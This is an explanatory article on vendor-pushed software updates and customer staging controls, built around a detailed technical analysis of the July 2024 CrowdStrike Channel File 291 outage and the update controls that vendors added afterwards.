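# Vendor-pushed updates that customers cannot stage: security agents, managed cloud services, firmware and AI clusters

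## What is a vendor-pushed update, and what does staging one mean?

A software update is a change to the code, data or settings of a computer system already in use. The organisation that runs the system decides when to install many updates, but a vendor-pushed update takes effect when the vendor chooses. Security software, cloud services and some hardware receive changes this way, sometimes several times a day. Most go unnoticed, but a faulty update can reach all of a customer's machines before the customer has tested it on any of them. This happened in July 2024, when an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world.

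The organisation that runs a set of machines and answers for them is the operator, whether it owns the machines or rents them.

### Two routes from vendor to machine

Suppose a firm has 1,000 Windows computers, and the vendor of its accounting program publishes a new version. An administrator downloads the installer, runs it on a few spare machines and checks that invoices still print. A week later she installs it on the rest. If something breaks, she still has the old installer. The vendor wrote the new version, but none of the firm's computers ran it until someone at the firm installed it.

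Now suppose the same firm runs CrowdStrike's Falcon, a security agent. The agent, which CrowdStrike calls a sensor, is software on each machine that watches for attacks and takes instructions from CrowdStrike's cloud. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes how new detection rules reached the sensors. CrowdStrike's engineers wrote the rules in a cloud system, where a program validated them. The system then sent them to the sensors in what the company calls a channel file. Each sensor saved the file to disk, and an interpreter inside the sensor read it and began looking for the new behaviour. Nobody at the customer downloaded, tested or approved the rules.

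Vendors have a decent reason to use the second route. Attackers change their methods quickly, and a detection rule that waits a week in a test lab protects nobody that week. But a faulty rule reaches customers just as quickly as a good one.

### Staging a change across 1,000 machines

Staging means applying a change to a few machines first and extending it to more only if those keep working properly. Each group is called a ring, and later rings are usually larger. Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's service for managing organisations' updates, has five rings by default, according to Microsoft's *Windows Autopatch groups overview*. The ring purposes below follow Microsoft's *Device registration overview*; the machine counts and waiting times are invented for the example firm.

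| Ring | Purpose | Machines | Wait before the next ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Trying the update before production | 10 | 1 day |
| Ring1 | Early adopters | 40 | 2 days |
| Ring2 | Quick rollout | 200 | 3 days |
| Ring3 | Broad rollout | 700 | 5 days |
| Last | Specialised devices and executives | 50 | – |

The ten Test machines are the canary, the first small group to receive a staged change. Google's *Canarying Releases* treats a canary as a kind of experiment, in which engineers compare the changed part of a system with the unchanged part, the control. The comparison is only useful if the canary resembles the rest of the system. Ten computers in the IT department are a poor canary for an accounting update if nobody in IT does the accounts. Google also notes that performance faults typically appear only under heavy load, so a canary that runs overnight, when load is light, may not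 reveal them.

The waits in the last column are called bake time, and they give faults time to appear before the update moves to the next ring. Microsoft's *Recommendations for safe deployment practices* advises waits of hours and days rather than minutes, getting longer with each group, so that people in different places and jobs have time to use the system normally. If a health check fails during a wait, the rollout stops, so a fault that appears on the first day affects only ten of the example firm's machines.

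Some machines should stay on one version of a program for a while. Perhaps a few of the 50 in the Last ring control a laboratory instrument that its maker has certified with only one version. The firm can pin that program, which means fixing it at one named version until someone deliberately changes it. CrowdStrike offered its customers a looser control for the sensor program itself. They could set parts of their fleet to the latest release (N), the one before (N-1) or the one before that (N-2). A machine set to N-1 still updates whenever the vendor publishes a release, but it installs the previous release instead of the new one.

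Rollback returns a component to its earlier version. This is probably easy for the accounting program on ten test machines, but Microsoft warns that rollback gets complex once a change has touched a database or other stored data, because the old program may be unable to read what the new one wrote. Engineers sometimes "roll forward" instead, fixing the fault with another update. Both remedies work only if the machine still starts and can accept instructions.

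### Where a fault does the most harm

Windows gives each application its own private memory, so when one crashes the others keep running, according to Microsoft's developer documentation. But all code in the kernel, the core of the operating system, shares one memory space. That includes drivers, the add-on programs that connect devices and some security tools to the system. If a kernel driver crashes, Windows crashes too.

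Security agents have often run partly in the kernel. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) gives four reasons: a kernel driver can see activity across the whole system, can load early enough in startup to catch malware that hides there, may process heavy network traffic faster, and is harder for an intruder to switch off. But an agent built to resist an attacker with administrator rights may also prevent the operator's own administrators from disabling it when it malfunctions. Because the agent runs on nearly every machine, one fault can stop nearly all of them. The part of this problem that comes from kernel code is shrinking. Microsoft's *What's next* announced the general release on 17 November 2026 of a Windows 11 platform that lets security vendors rely less on kernel code.

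A cluster is a group of machines working as one system. The machines that run the workloads are called nodes, and the services that decide what runs where are called the control plane. A broken node stops the work on that node, but a broken control plane can leave every node running while nobody can start, move or repair anything on them. Large online services have control planes too. Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for other firms' websites, had a global outage on 18 November 2025. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), customers without an open session or an access token for the company's programming interface could not log in to change their settings when they most needed to.

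Firmware is the low-level software inside a device such as a processor, a network card or the management controller that staff use to operate a server remotely. It starts before the operating system, so a bad version can leave the operator without a working system to repair it from. Somebody may then have to visit the machine or replace the part.

### A program, its data, and a service at the other end of a network

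People say "update" for three rather different things, and a rollout policy that covers one of them may not touch the others.

The familiar kind of update replaces a program. A new CrowdStrike sensor release is an example, and the N, N-1 and N-2 choices applied to such releases.

A content update changes the data a program reads but not the program itself. CrowdStrike's Rapid Response Content, the detection rules in the channel files, is an example. In its glossary, the company aptly compares channel files to instruction manuals for sensors, since new instructions can change what a machine does as much as a new program can. They can also trigger a latent fault, a defect already installed that does no harm until later data or load sets it off. Microsoft, describing how it runs its Azure cloud, says configuration changes usually have less dramatic effects than code changes, but that none is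 free of the risk of activating a hidden defect. Calling an update "only data" therefore offers little reassurance unless someone has tested the program against that data.

Cloudflare's software releases went first to employees' traffic, then to growing shares of customers, and reverted automatically if something looked wrong. But its configuration changes skipped these steps and reached 90% of its servers within seconds. Such changes started both the November outage and another on 5 December 2025. By May 2026, Cloudflare had built a system that sends out most internal configuration changes gradually, with health checks and automatic rollback.

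The remaining kind of update is a change to a service that the customer only calls over a network. Website owners using Cloudflare, for example, installed nothing in either outage. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, told the US standards agency NIST that cloud providers generally supply services rather than software, and take full responsibility for operating them. This saves the customer a great deal of work, but it also leaves them with nothing to install or test first and no old version to go back to. When the provider changes the service, the customer's software starts getting different responses.

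### The vendor's staging and the customer's staging

Vendors do stage their updates, and the big cloud companies do it carefully. Azure changes go first to canary regions, which are whole sets of data centres that host Microsoft's own services and some invited customers. The changes then go through a pilot phase on more varied hardware before spreading region by region, with mandatory waiting periods, called bake times, between stages. AWS's *Use staggered deployment and release strategies* recommends waves of increasing size, each starting with a single server or similar unit. Google Cloud typically spreads automatic upgrades over several weeks across all the clusters it manages for customers.

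All of this is staging across the vendor's customers. It limits how many customers a bad change hurts. It doesn't necessarily limit how badly it hurts any one of them. If all 1,000 of the example firm's machines happen to fall in the vendor's third wave, they all change together, and from inside the firm the rollout looks like no staging at all. A customer in the first wave is worse placed still, being the canary for everyone else. (Cloudflare starts with its free customers.)

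In customer staging, an operator applies a change to its own machines in an order it chooses. This can catch faults that the vendor's rollout would miss, such as a clash with a program that only that operator uses. The vendor's health checks may never detect a problem on a few dozen unusual machines among millions.

Vendor staging and customer staging sometimes overlap. AWS divides each region into physically separate Availability Zones and avoids changing more than one of a region's zones at the same time. An operator that has spread its service over several zones therefore gets some of the benefit of customer staging without arranging anything. But Amazon still decides the order and pace, and a vendor can skip its own staging. Microsoft says it can deploy a change to all of Azure at once to close an extremely critical security hole, though it calls exceptions to its normal process very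 rare.

The same distinction applies to vendors' promises. After the 2024 outage, Microsoft and its security partners agreed that all updates to security products must be gradual, use deployment rings and be monitored. As worded, this commits vendors to staging their own rollouts. Operators could benefit greatly from that and still have no say over which of their machines update first.

### Five questions to ask of any update

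Whether an operator controls an update is seldom a plain yes or no. Five questions break it up:

1. Does the operator get notice before the change takes effect?
2. Can it try the change on a subset of its own machines?
3. Can it delay the change?
4. Can it refuse the change?
5. Can it reverse the change afterwards?

For the accounting program, the answer to all five questions is yes. For a change inside a service the firm merely calls, the only yes may be for notice, unless the vendor keeps the old version running alongside the new one. If the vendor doesn't, the firm can refuse the change only by leaving the service.

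Being able to delay an update is different from being able to refuse it. A customer who can hold an upgrade for 90 days has time to test it and prepare, but on day 91 the upgrade arrives whatever the tests found. It also matters who can reverse an update, because if only the vendor can withdraw a bad one, the customer has to wait for the vendor to notice the problem.

Governments have endorsed part of this list. *Safe Software Deployment* (2024), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and the Australian Cyber Security Centre, asks vendors to announce major updates in advance, let customers control the deployment schedule, and write down how they will return systems to a working state. It doesn't ask for a right to refuse updates. The agencies are wary of customers staying on older releases, since a delayed update may fix a hole that attackers already know about. This is a serious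 objection to treating five yeses as the ideal for every component, because an operator that can refuse security fixes will sometimes refuse one it needs.

### Who enforces the answer

Even when the answer to one of the five questions is yes, it may depend on the vendor's cooperation. Google Kubernetes Engine, Google's managed service for running clusters, lets a customer set a "maintenance exclusion" that blocks all control plane upgrades for up to 90 days. This setting is vendor-enforced, meaning it works only because Google's own system applies it. Google will usually honour the exclusion but can override it. Its documentation lists cases in which it may upgrade a cluster anyway, for instance when the cluster's version has reached the end of support. Google has a reasonable motive for this, because old versions eventually stop receiving security patches.

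An operator-enforced gate blocks every update until the operator acts. App Control for Business, a Windows feature, comes close. An organisation lists the kernel drivers that may load on its machines, and Windows blocks the rest. If the list names one exact version of a security vendor's driver, a newer version will not load until the operator adds it, even if the vendor's cloud sends it. A list that accepts anything the vendor has signed would let the new driver load. Because the gate depends on Windows, it is a much better barrier against other vendors than against Microsoft. It also does not stop content updates that an approved driver reads from disk, because those updates are not drivers.

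## What failed on 19 July 2024, and why did rollout policies not stop it?

CrowdStrike crashed its customers' Windows machines with a content update, a data file that an already approved driver read from disk. The defect behind the crashes had been in the sensor program for almost five months. Customers could test that program at their own pace, but not the data file, which went to every connected Windows sensor at once.

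### Twenty values for 21 fields

Windows programs often exchange data through named pipes, channels that one program opens under a name so that others can connect. Intruders' tools use them too. CrowdStrike's sensor version 7.11, released to all customers on 28 February 2024, could check pipe activity for signs of an attack.

According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), each sensor release contains templates, and each template has fields for the facts that the sensor can supply about a type of event. A template instance arrives later, in a channel file, and gives a pattern for each field. An interpreter inside the sensor compares the patterns with the facts. If a detection rule does not depend on a field, its author can enter a wildcard, which matches anything.

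CrowdStrike's definition of the pipe template had 21 fields, but the sensor code supplied the interpreter with only 20 values. For months the mismatch made no difference, because every instance had a wildcard in the 21st field and the interpreter never read the missing value. CrowdStrike released the first instance on 5 March and three more in April, and all four worked normally.

On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more instances in a new version of the file that carried them, Channel File 291. Their purpose, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024), was to catch newly observed pipes that common attack tools were using. One of the two had a specific pattern in the 21st field. On a machine that received it, the next pipe event led to a crash:

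1. Windows notified CrowdStrike's driver of the pipe activity.
2. The driver collected its 20 values and made a list of 20 memory addresses, one for each value.
3. The new instance called for the 21st value, so the interpreter took whatever lay in memory just past the end of the list and used it as an address.
4. A safety check looked for an empty address. This one was wrong but not empty, so the check passed.
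5. The driver tried to read from the wrong address, where no valid memory existed, and Windows stopped with a blue error screen.

Programmers call this an out-of-bounds read. The interpreter did not check that the requested position was within the list. CrowdStrike added this check on 25 July.

Microsoft examined crash reports and confirmed both the out-of-bounds read and the presence of Channel File 291, but it did not trace how the file caused the read. That explanation comes from CrowdStrike's own analysis. The evidence for it is good, because a memory dump from a crashed machine shows 20 valid addresses followed by a 21st value that is not a valid address.

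Earlier update files also had 21 fields, but the July file was the first with a pattern that required the sensor to read the last one. The shorter explanation in CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), that the sensor expected 20 fields and the July update provided 21, makes the July file sound malformed.

### Why the tests and the validator missed it

CrowdStrike tested the template with a fixed set of 12 automated cases, using hand-picked patterns that each had a wildcard in the 21st field. The tests ran on all supported versions of Windows and checked that the right data reached the template and produced the right alerts. But because of the wildcard, none of them read the 21st field, so running them more often or on more machines would not have helped.

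A stress test on 5 March had much the same gap. It used an instance that matched any possible value, which was sensible for putting a heavy load on the sensor but unlikely to show whether all 21 values existed.

The last check before release was the Content Validator, a program that compares each channel file with the definition of its template. The definition and the file both listed 21 fields, so the validator passed the file. Nobody had compared the definition with the sensor's code. CrowdStrike added that comparison to its build tools on 27 July and found no other template with the same mistake.

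CrowdStrike apparently never loaded the two July instances into a working sensor before releasing them. It had run a test instance in March, and then relied on the validator and the success of earlier releases. Loading the July instances on a single office computer running version 7.11 would very likely have crashed it within minutes.

Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, told a congressional hearing on 24 September 2024 that the file had tested as good and that nobody had departed from the company's process. The transcript, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025), also contains written questions about a news report in which almost two dozen former employees accused CrowdStrike of putting speed before quality. CrowdStrike denied that a lack of quality control had caused the outage. That denial is hard to accept if "quality control" has its ordinary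 meaning. If staff followed a process that let them release a file nobody had tried on a real machine, the process itself lacked adequate quality control.

### A sensor policy that did not cover channel files

CrowdStrike released the sensor program more carefully than it released channel files. A new sensor version went first to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could hold machines back with the N-1 and N-2 settings. CrowdStrike says that customers had "complete control" over the deployment of the sensor, which is fair for the program itself. But neither the staged release nor the customer settings applied to channel files. Meyers testified that CrowdStrike sent out 10 to 12 content updates a day and that they went "to all customers in one session".

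Suppose the example firm had set its ten Test machines to N and its other 990 machines to N-2. Suppose also that even N-2 was 7.11 or newer by July, which is plausible because 7.11 had come out almost five months earlier.

| When | Ten Test machines (N) | 990 production machines (N-2) |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | Install 7.11; no crashes | Stay on an older release |
| Two sensor releases later | Install the newest release; no crashes | Install 7.11; no crashes |
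| 19 July, from 04:09 UTC | Receive the new channel file and crash | Receive the new channel file and crash |

The firm made no mistake. It tried 7.11 on ten machines, watched them until CrowdStrike had published two more releases, and saw no problem because nothing had yet triggered the defect. The policy spread the defective version through the firm gradually, but the file that triggered the defect reached every machine at once. The Test machines therefore crashed at the same time as the others and gave no warning.

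Which machines escaped depended largely on the time of day, because only machines online between 04:09 and 05:27 UTC could receive the bad file. That was just after midnight in New York and mid-afternoon in Sydney, so a switched-off laptop in a New York office was safer than a carefully managed server set to N-2. A firm still running a release older than 7.11 would also have escaped, because the older program had no pipe template. But it would have escaped by luck, since its version policy did not delay the file. Macs and Linux machines kept running because they do not use Channel File 291.

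Customers got no notice of a channel file. They could not try it on a few machines first, delay it or refuse it unless they disconnected the sensor from CrowdStrike's cloud or removed it. They could reverse the July file, but mostly by hand and one machine at a time. CrowdStrike has since given customers some control over content updates.

### Repairing the machines

CrowdStrike replaced the bad file at 05:27 UTC, 78 minutes after releasing it. It published its *Tech Alert* (2024) three minutes later and added repair instructions at 06:30. At 12:40 it added a search customers could run to find machines that had received a channel file during the outage and then stopped reporting.

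When a crashed machine restarted, the driver loaded early in startup and read the bad file from disk again, and the machine often crashed before it had been online long enough to download the replacement. CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* (2024) still advised customers to try restarting, preferably with a network cable plugged in, because a cable connects faster than Wi-Fi.

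If that failed, someone had to start the machine in Safe Mode or the Windows recovery environment, find the CrowdStrike folder, delete the file and restart. If the machine used BitLocker, the disk encryption built into Windows, they might also need a recovery key. Operators of cloud servers had no physical access to them, but could detach the virtual disk, attach it to a healthy server, delete the file there and move the disk back. They could also restore a snapshot from before 04:09, but would lose whatever the server had stored since.

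This repair is not difficult on one machine, but repairing a whole organisation's machines took a great deal of labour, and some were far from anyone who knew how to do it. Representative Mike Ezell of Mississippi said at the hearing that rural communities could have waited days for the right IT person to arrive. Meyers had offered to drive ten hours to one customer himself. Microsoft (2024) had more than 5,000 support engineers working around the clock and issued a recovery tool, and CrowdStrike made a USB drive that deleted the file automatically. Meanwhile, criminals sent malware disguised as recovery manuals and Falcon updates.

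By 23 July CrowdStrike also had a remote method for recovering machines. It added its own file to Falcon's list of known-bad files, which could end the cycle of crashes on machines with a strong network connection without a technician visiting them. Meyers said most of the recovery came after the company automated the work.

CrowdStrike measured the recovery by comparing the number of Windows sensors online with the number before the update. The figure had passed 97% by 24 July and reached about 99% on 29 July, when the remaining gap was no larger than the usual weekly variation. These percentages slightly overstate the recovery because they include sensors on machines that never crashed. If half of the machines had crashed, for example, 97% would mean that 6% of those were still down after five days. A machine's sensor can also be back online while the booking system or patient database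 on that machine is still not working.

### How much harm it did

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update hit about 8.5 million Windows devices, less than one percent of the world's total. That percentage understates the damage, because large organisations with critical services were especially likely to use Falcon. In April 2024, CrowdStrike's customers included 298 of the Fortune 500 companies and 43 of the 50 US states.

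Airlines grounded flights, hospitals cancelled operations, and some emergency call centres stopped working. In the UK, EMIS Web, a system that more than half of GP practices use, went down (Computer Weekly, *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*, 2024). The chairman of the hearing said that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, also had trouble. Representative Eric Swalwell quoted an estimate of $5.4 billion in losses from the insurer Parametrix. Delta Air Lines later sued CrowdStrike over its own losses.

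Better measurements are available for hospitals. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) used their existing system for detecting ransomware attacks on US hospitals. Every few hours it probed the hospitals' internet addresses and, separately, the interfaces through which their patient-record systems exchange data. Of the 2,232 hospitals with usable data, 759 (34%) showed a disruption immediately after the update.

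The probes of hospital record interfaces found 128 failures on 19 July, compared with an average of 6 a day in the two weeks before and 10.5 a day in the two weeks after. A jump that large is hard to explain by anything except the outage.

The researchers then tried to identify what each of 1,098 disrupted services did. They judged that 239 (22%) were directly related to patient care, including systems for viewing scans, monitoring fetuses and opening patient records. Another 169 supported hospital operations, such as staff scheduling. More than half were not relevant to patients or could not be identified. This group included donation pages and systems for testing software.

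Of the 553 hospitals whose disruptions showed up in the address scans, 321 recovered within six hours, but 43 took more than two days. The paper labels these as counts of "services", but its percentages work only if they are counts of the 553 hospitals. These recoveries were faster than the general recovery that Meyers described, perhaps because hospitals repaired their internet-facing servers before their desktop computers, which the scans were less likely to detect.

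An outside scan cannot show whether a nurse found another way to open a record or whether any patient was harmed. The study also covered only users of Epic's record software, and its methods had difficulty detecting services in the cloud or behind firewalls. The 34% figure is good evidence of widespread disruption, but it may be too high or too low for American hospitals as a whole.

### Was the file data or code?

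CrowdStrike has consistently maintained that its channel files are configuration data, not code or kernel drivers. The distinction mattered because the company staged its code updates and let customers delay them, but did neither for content updates, including channel files.

CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* gives the fullest argument that channel files are not code. Their names end in .sys, like those of Windows drivers, but they contain no machine instructions. They hold settings and inputs for rules that CrowdStrike has already written into the sensor, and the driver has no general-purpose interpreter that could run a program hidden in one.

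This seems right as a description of the file. The design also has a security benefit, since a driver that accepts only settings gives an attacker much less to exploit than one that runs any code it receives. CrowdStrike and an outside reviewer concluded that an attacker could not have exploited the July defect, which made the driver read from a wrong address but did not let anyone write to an address of their choice.

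But a program can crash without any new instructions. According to CrowdStrike's analysis of the memory dump, the driver tried to read a position specified by a number in Channel File 291. A machine could work normally on 18 July and crash on 19 July with the same driver, because a different number in a data file had changed which part of memory the kernel read. Such a data update therefore calls for much the same care in release as a code change.

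The harm was also greater because the sensor read the file in a kernel driver, where a crash also crashes Windows. CrowdStrike had designed its interpreter to handle errors from bad content, but according to the crash report in its own analysis, a driver's error handling cannot catch this kind of memory fault.

Microsoft recommends that security agents keep only a small driver in the kernel, to collect data and enforce decisions, and read content files in a separate process outside it. It made the same change for font files, which Windows used to read in the kernel. With this design, the July file would probably have crashed one CrowdStrike process and left Windows running.

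CrowdStrike defends keeping much of its sensor in the kernel. Meyers told the subcommittee that software can crash outside the kernel too, though he agreed that the damage is then limited to one application. The company also still supports customers on Windows 7, which lacks many of the newer features for working outside the kernel, and it ships a single kernel-level sensor for all Windows versions. These are decent reasons to keep much of the sensor in the kernel, but weaker ones for sending it new data files several times a day without trying each one first. The sensor switches off some functions on versions of the Windows kernel that CrowdStrike has not fully tested, but CrowdStrike had no comparable safeguard for untested content.

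Microsoft's driver certification did not prevent the failure. CrowdStrike submits each sensor release to Microsoft's programme, and the tests use the channel files current at the time. Certification of version 7.11 therefore could not cover a file that CrowdStrike wrote months later. CrowdStrike has denied reports that it bypassed any kernel-related process, and it had no need to, because the certified driver stayed the same and only its data changed.

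Nobody could put a dozen content updates a day through full driver certification, so the need for speed is the best defence of how CrowdStrike handled them. But a trial on one test machine takes minutes, and sending a file to a small share of customers first might take an hour or two. It isn't clear that the July file was too urgent for that. In its first technical account, CrowdStrike said the file targeted named pipes that attackers were already using, but in its review four days later, the company said the purpose was to gather data on possible new techniques.

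Meyers said that CrowdStrike now treats content updates as code, which he did not believe was an industry standard. The precautions were not new, however. In his prepared statement for the hearing, Swalwell recalled that another security company, Symantec, had crashed Windows machines with a faulty update in 2007. Symantec then began releasing updates incrementally, removed code from the kernel and built a way to restore broken machines automatically.

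## What control have customers of security agents gained since?

CrowdStrike's customers can now stage many of its content updates. They can send an update to a few test machines first, delay it on the others for up to 72 hours, pause most categories of content, or pin a category at one version. They could do none of this at the time of the July 2024 crash. But they still depend on CrowdStrike's cloud to apply the settings, and the settings may not cover the type of content that caused the crash.

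### The first controls

By 1 August 2024, thirteen days after the outage, CrowdStrike had paused all channel files while it changed how it released them, according to *CrowdStrike Alert* (2024), a running notice from MCNC, a North Carolina organisation that manages Falcon for its clients. The pause caused problems because the sensor may need new channel files to work fully after Microsoft patches Windows. Without them, some machines had dropped into Reduced Functionality Mode, in which the sensor stops monitoring the more sensitive parts of Windows, and were slightly more likely to crash. MCNC was strongly advising its clients to ask CrowdStrike for more channel files.

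CrowdStrike planned to resume deliveries on 7 August with a new setting. A customer could take content early in CrowdStrike's rollout, take it later with most other customers, or pause it. But the setting applied to all of a customer's machines, so the example firm could not have updated ten machines before the other 990. MCNC told its clients to stay with the default.

CrowdStrike later added finer controls. Its *One Year Later* (2025) reported that customers could set different schedules for test systems, workstations and critical infrastructure. The company had also added pinning and a dashboard showing how far each release has rolled out and when each machine last received one.

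### What a customer can set

CrowdStrike's *content_update_policy* documents the settings for customers who manage Falcon with Terraform, a tool that configures systems from written files. A policy applies to chosen groups of machines and covers four categories of content. Coggle's *Falcon Administrator*, a set of anonymous study notes and so a weaker source, describes what each one contains:

- System critical: content that keeps the sensor running stably.
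- Sensor operations: compatibility data, including what the sensor needs to work with new Windows and Linux kernels.
- Vulnerability management: definitions of known security holes.
- Rapid response: lists of what to allow and what to block, which CrowdStrike uses to correct false alarms and missed attacks.

For each category, the customer assigns the machines to a ring. Machines in the early access ring get new content as soon as it passes CrowdStrike's internal tests. Machines in the general availability ring get it in phases after the early-access machines have run it successfully, and the customer can add a delay of 1, 2, 4, 8, 12, 24, 48 or 72 hours. The customer can also pause a category, which stops new content until someone changes the setting.

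Customers cannot pause system critical content. According to the same documentation, however, they can pin it, and a pinned category does not move to newer versions automatically. CrowdStrike's *Content Update Policies*, a reference for programmers, also lists system critical content among the categories that customers can pin. Pinning this category and leaving the pin in place seems to have the same effect as pausing it.

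A pin probably does not expire. The Terraform settings have no field for an end date, and the programmers' reference has separate commands to set and remove a pin. But customers can pin only to versions that CrowdStrike makes available for pinning, so they may not be able to pin to a much older one.

### A policy for 1,000 machines

Suppose the example firm divides its Windows computers into ten test machines, 940 ordinary ones and 50 critical ones. It might choose these settings, where the hours are the delay after general availability:

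| Content category | 10 test machines | 940 ordinary machines | 50 critical machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| System critical | Early access | 24 hours | 72 hours |
| Sensor operations | Early access | 24 hours | 72 hours |
| Vulnerability management | Early access | 4 hours | 24 hours |
| Rapid response | Early access | 4 hours | 24 hours |

Suppose CrowdStrike releases a sensor operations file to early access at 09:00 on Monday and to general availability at 15:00, a six-hour gap invented for this example. The test machines receive the file on Monday morning. The ordinary machines cannot receive it before 15:00 on Tuesday, and the critical ones cannot receive it before 15:00 on Thursday. If the test machines crash, the firm has more than a day to pause the category or pin the previous version everywhere else. If nobody checks the test machines until Friday, the faulty file reaches all 1,000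 computers unless CrowdStrike withdraws it first.

CrowdStrike withdrew the July 2024 file after 78 minutes, so a policy like this with even a two-hour delay would have kept it off the ordinary and critical machines without any action by the customer. This assumes that the policy covered the file, which is uncertain.

By contrast, CrowdStrike's own sample policy for critical systems delays sensor operations content by 72 hours, system critical content by 48 and vulnerability data by 24, but adds no delay to rapid response content. This is defensible because blocking a new attack is urgent, and the sample may be meant mainly to show customers how to write a policy. But a firm that copied the sample would have no extra protection in the one category that shares its name with the content that failed.

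### The five questions again

| Question | Channel files in July 2024 | The four categories now |
|---|---|---|
| Does the operator get notice? | No | Partly, through release notes and the dashboard |
| Can it try the change on a subset? | No | Yes |
| Can it delay the change? | No | Yes, by up to 72 hours, or longer by pausing or pinning |
| Can it refuse the change? | Only by disconnecting or removing the sensor | Yes, though system critical content only by pinning |
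| Can it reverse the change? | Mostly by hand | Yes, by pinning an older version, if the machine still starts and connects |

Customers now have much more control over updates. Notice of updates is the weakest gain, because few firms have anyone free to study a dozen release notes a day. In practice, a firm has to write its deployment rules in advance and let them run. CrowdStrike also offers automated workflows that can change the deployment settings when conditions change.

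Pinning an older version is much better at stopping a bad file from spreading than at recovering machines that already have it. A machine that crashes before it can contact CrowdStrike's cloud cannot receive its administrator's instruction to use the older version.

All of these settings are vendor-enforced. The customer records a choice in CrowdStrike's cloud, and CrowdStrike's distribution system decides which files to send to which sensors. If that system has a bug, or CrowdStrike makes an exception in an emergency, the policy doesn't let the customer's own machines refuse the file, whereas an operator-enforced gate would. This risk is probably small on an ordinary day, because CrowdStrike has good commercial reasons after 2024 to respect its customers' choices.

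Customers also have reasons not to delay updates for too long. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress, shares updates* quotes Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike warning that customers who wait will lack the latest threat intelligence. According to Mount Holyoke College's *Understand Crowdstrike Falcon Sensor updates*, CrowdStrike also recommends that machines stay within two versions of the latest sensor release to qualify for its breach warranty. The normal track has about ten releases a year, so a machine that stopped updating would fall outside that limit in three or four months. A slower track has releases in June and December, each with 12 months of support.

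### Content outside the four categories

The "rapid response" category in a customer's policy is narrower than what CrowdStrike calls Rapid Response Content. The Terraform documentation and the programmers' reference both describe the category as covering allow and block lists. But the July 2024 file contained patterns of behaviour to look for in named pipes, and after the outage CrowdStrike described Rapid Response Content as "behavioral heuristics", meaning rules of thumb for recognising an attack from what a program does.

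The study notes list these behavioural rules as a separate type of channel file, beyond the four categories. They also list files that result from a customer's own actions, such as changing a policy in the Falcon console. Those files raise little concern about control, because the customer started the change. The behavioural rules matter much more, because they are the files most similar to the one that caused the outage and, if the notes are right, customers have no documented way to delay or pin them.

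The evidence suggests this gap exists but does not prove it. The notes are anonymous, and the August 2024 controls seem to have included behavioural content, since MCNC described the rapid response files as changing the agent's logic to deal with new threats. Meyers (2024), in *Testimony of Adam Meyers*, also mentioned additional customer controls over configuration updates without excluding any type. But the names in the current documentation match the notes, so operators cannot be sure that a 72-hour delay on "rapid response" would hold back another Channel File 291. CrowdStrike could settle the matter by publishing which channel files each category covers.

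### What CrowdStrike changed on its own side

Customers depend on CrowdStrike's own rollout for any content they cannot stage, and that rollout is much safer than it was. Meyers testified that CrowdStrike now releases Rapid Response Content to successively larger rings, so that it can watch for problems and roll a change back before it spreads. By July 2025 the company had built a new content distribution system that automates these steps using health measurements it calls "golden signals". A properly run first ring would very likely have stopped the July 2024 file.

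CrowdStrike also told the House Committee on Homeland Security in writing that it had prevented anyone from creating the problematic type of file again, which deals with the known defect. The rings are more valuable in the long run because they do not require anyone to predict the next defect.

The other notable change is that the newer Windows and macOS sensors detect a crash loop like the one in 2024 and switch the system into a safe mode without human help. The machine still crashes at first, and the recovery code has to run before whatever is causing the crash. But if recovery works, a technician no longer has to visit every machine. CrowdStrike has also built a toolkit for repairing a system from outside when it cannot repair itself.

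CrowdStrike says its new laboratory tests thousands of combinations of operating systems, kernels, hardware and other companies' programs. It also planned to test its products as particular customers deploy them. Those tests could catch some conflicts that now appear only on a customer's own test machines, though no vendor can reproduce every customer's mix of software. *One Year Later* is the company's account of its own work, and it gives no figures for how often self-recovery succeeds or how many bad releases the rings have stopped.

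### Microsoft's conditions, and the way out of the kernel

Microsoft now requires members of the Microsoft Virus Initiative, its programme for companies that make Windows antivirus products, to deploy updates gradually and monitor them, as Microsoft and its security partners agreed after the outage. Members must also test how they would respond to an incident. The programme does not require them to let customers delay updates, pause them or pin a version, so these controls still differ between products.

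Microsoft is also giving vendors a new platform that lets them move their agents out of the kernel. It planned a private preview for members of the programme in July 2025 and announced general release for 17 November 2026. As of early December 2026, vendors have had the finished version for less than three weeks. They have to rebuild their agents for the platform, and customers then have to install them, so most Windows machines with a third-party security agent almost certainly still run part of that agent in the kernel.

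CrowdStrike defended kernel access in its written answers to the House committee, for much the same reasons that Microsoft has listed. In July 2025 it still called that access critical, arguing that attackers also work in the kernel by exploiting legitimate drivers. It promised to adopt Microsoft's alternatives when they match or surpass what the kernel offers, and started a project under Alex Ionescu, its chief technology innovation officer, to explore them.

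The argument about attackers is serious, but CrowdStrike itself will decide when the alternatives are good enough, and it has set no date.

Moving security agents out of the kernel would also solve only part of the problem, because it would not give customers control over when updates arrive. An agent outside the kernel could still mistake an important program for malware and block it on every machine in the firm at once.

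### Two other agents

Trellix, a rival security vendor, lets administrators assign each group of machines to the evaluation, current or previous branch of content. Testers can receive the newest content, most workstations the version before, and critical infrastructure the one before that. In 2024, CrowdStrike offered this arrangement only for the sensor program. In the hosted version of Trellix's management console, new content arrives automatically, but administrators choose when to pass it on to users' machines. This is Trellix's account of its own product, but the design is closer to ordinary customer staging than a delay of a few hours is.

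According to Microsoft's documentation, administrators of Microsoft Defender, the agent built into Windows, can place machines in preview, staged or broad channels for monthly updates to the program and its detection engine. Another channel, for critical machines, adds a 48-hour delay. Administrators have fewer choices for the daily detection data. Microsoft supplies both Defender and Windows, so a customer who distrusts one of its update channels gains little by relying on another.

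### Linux agents

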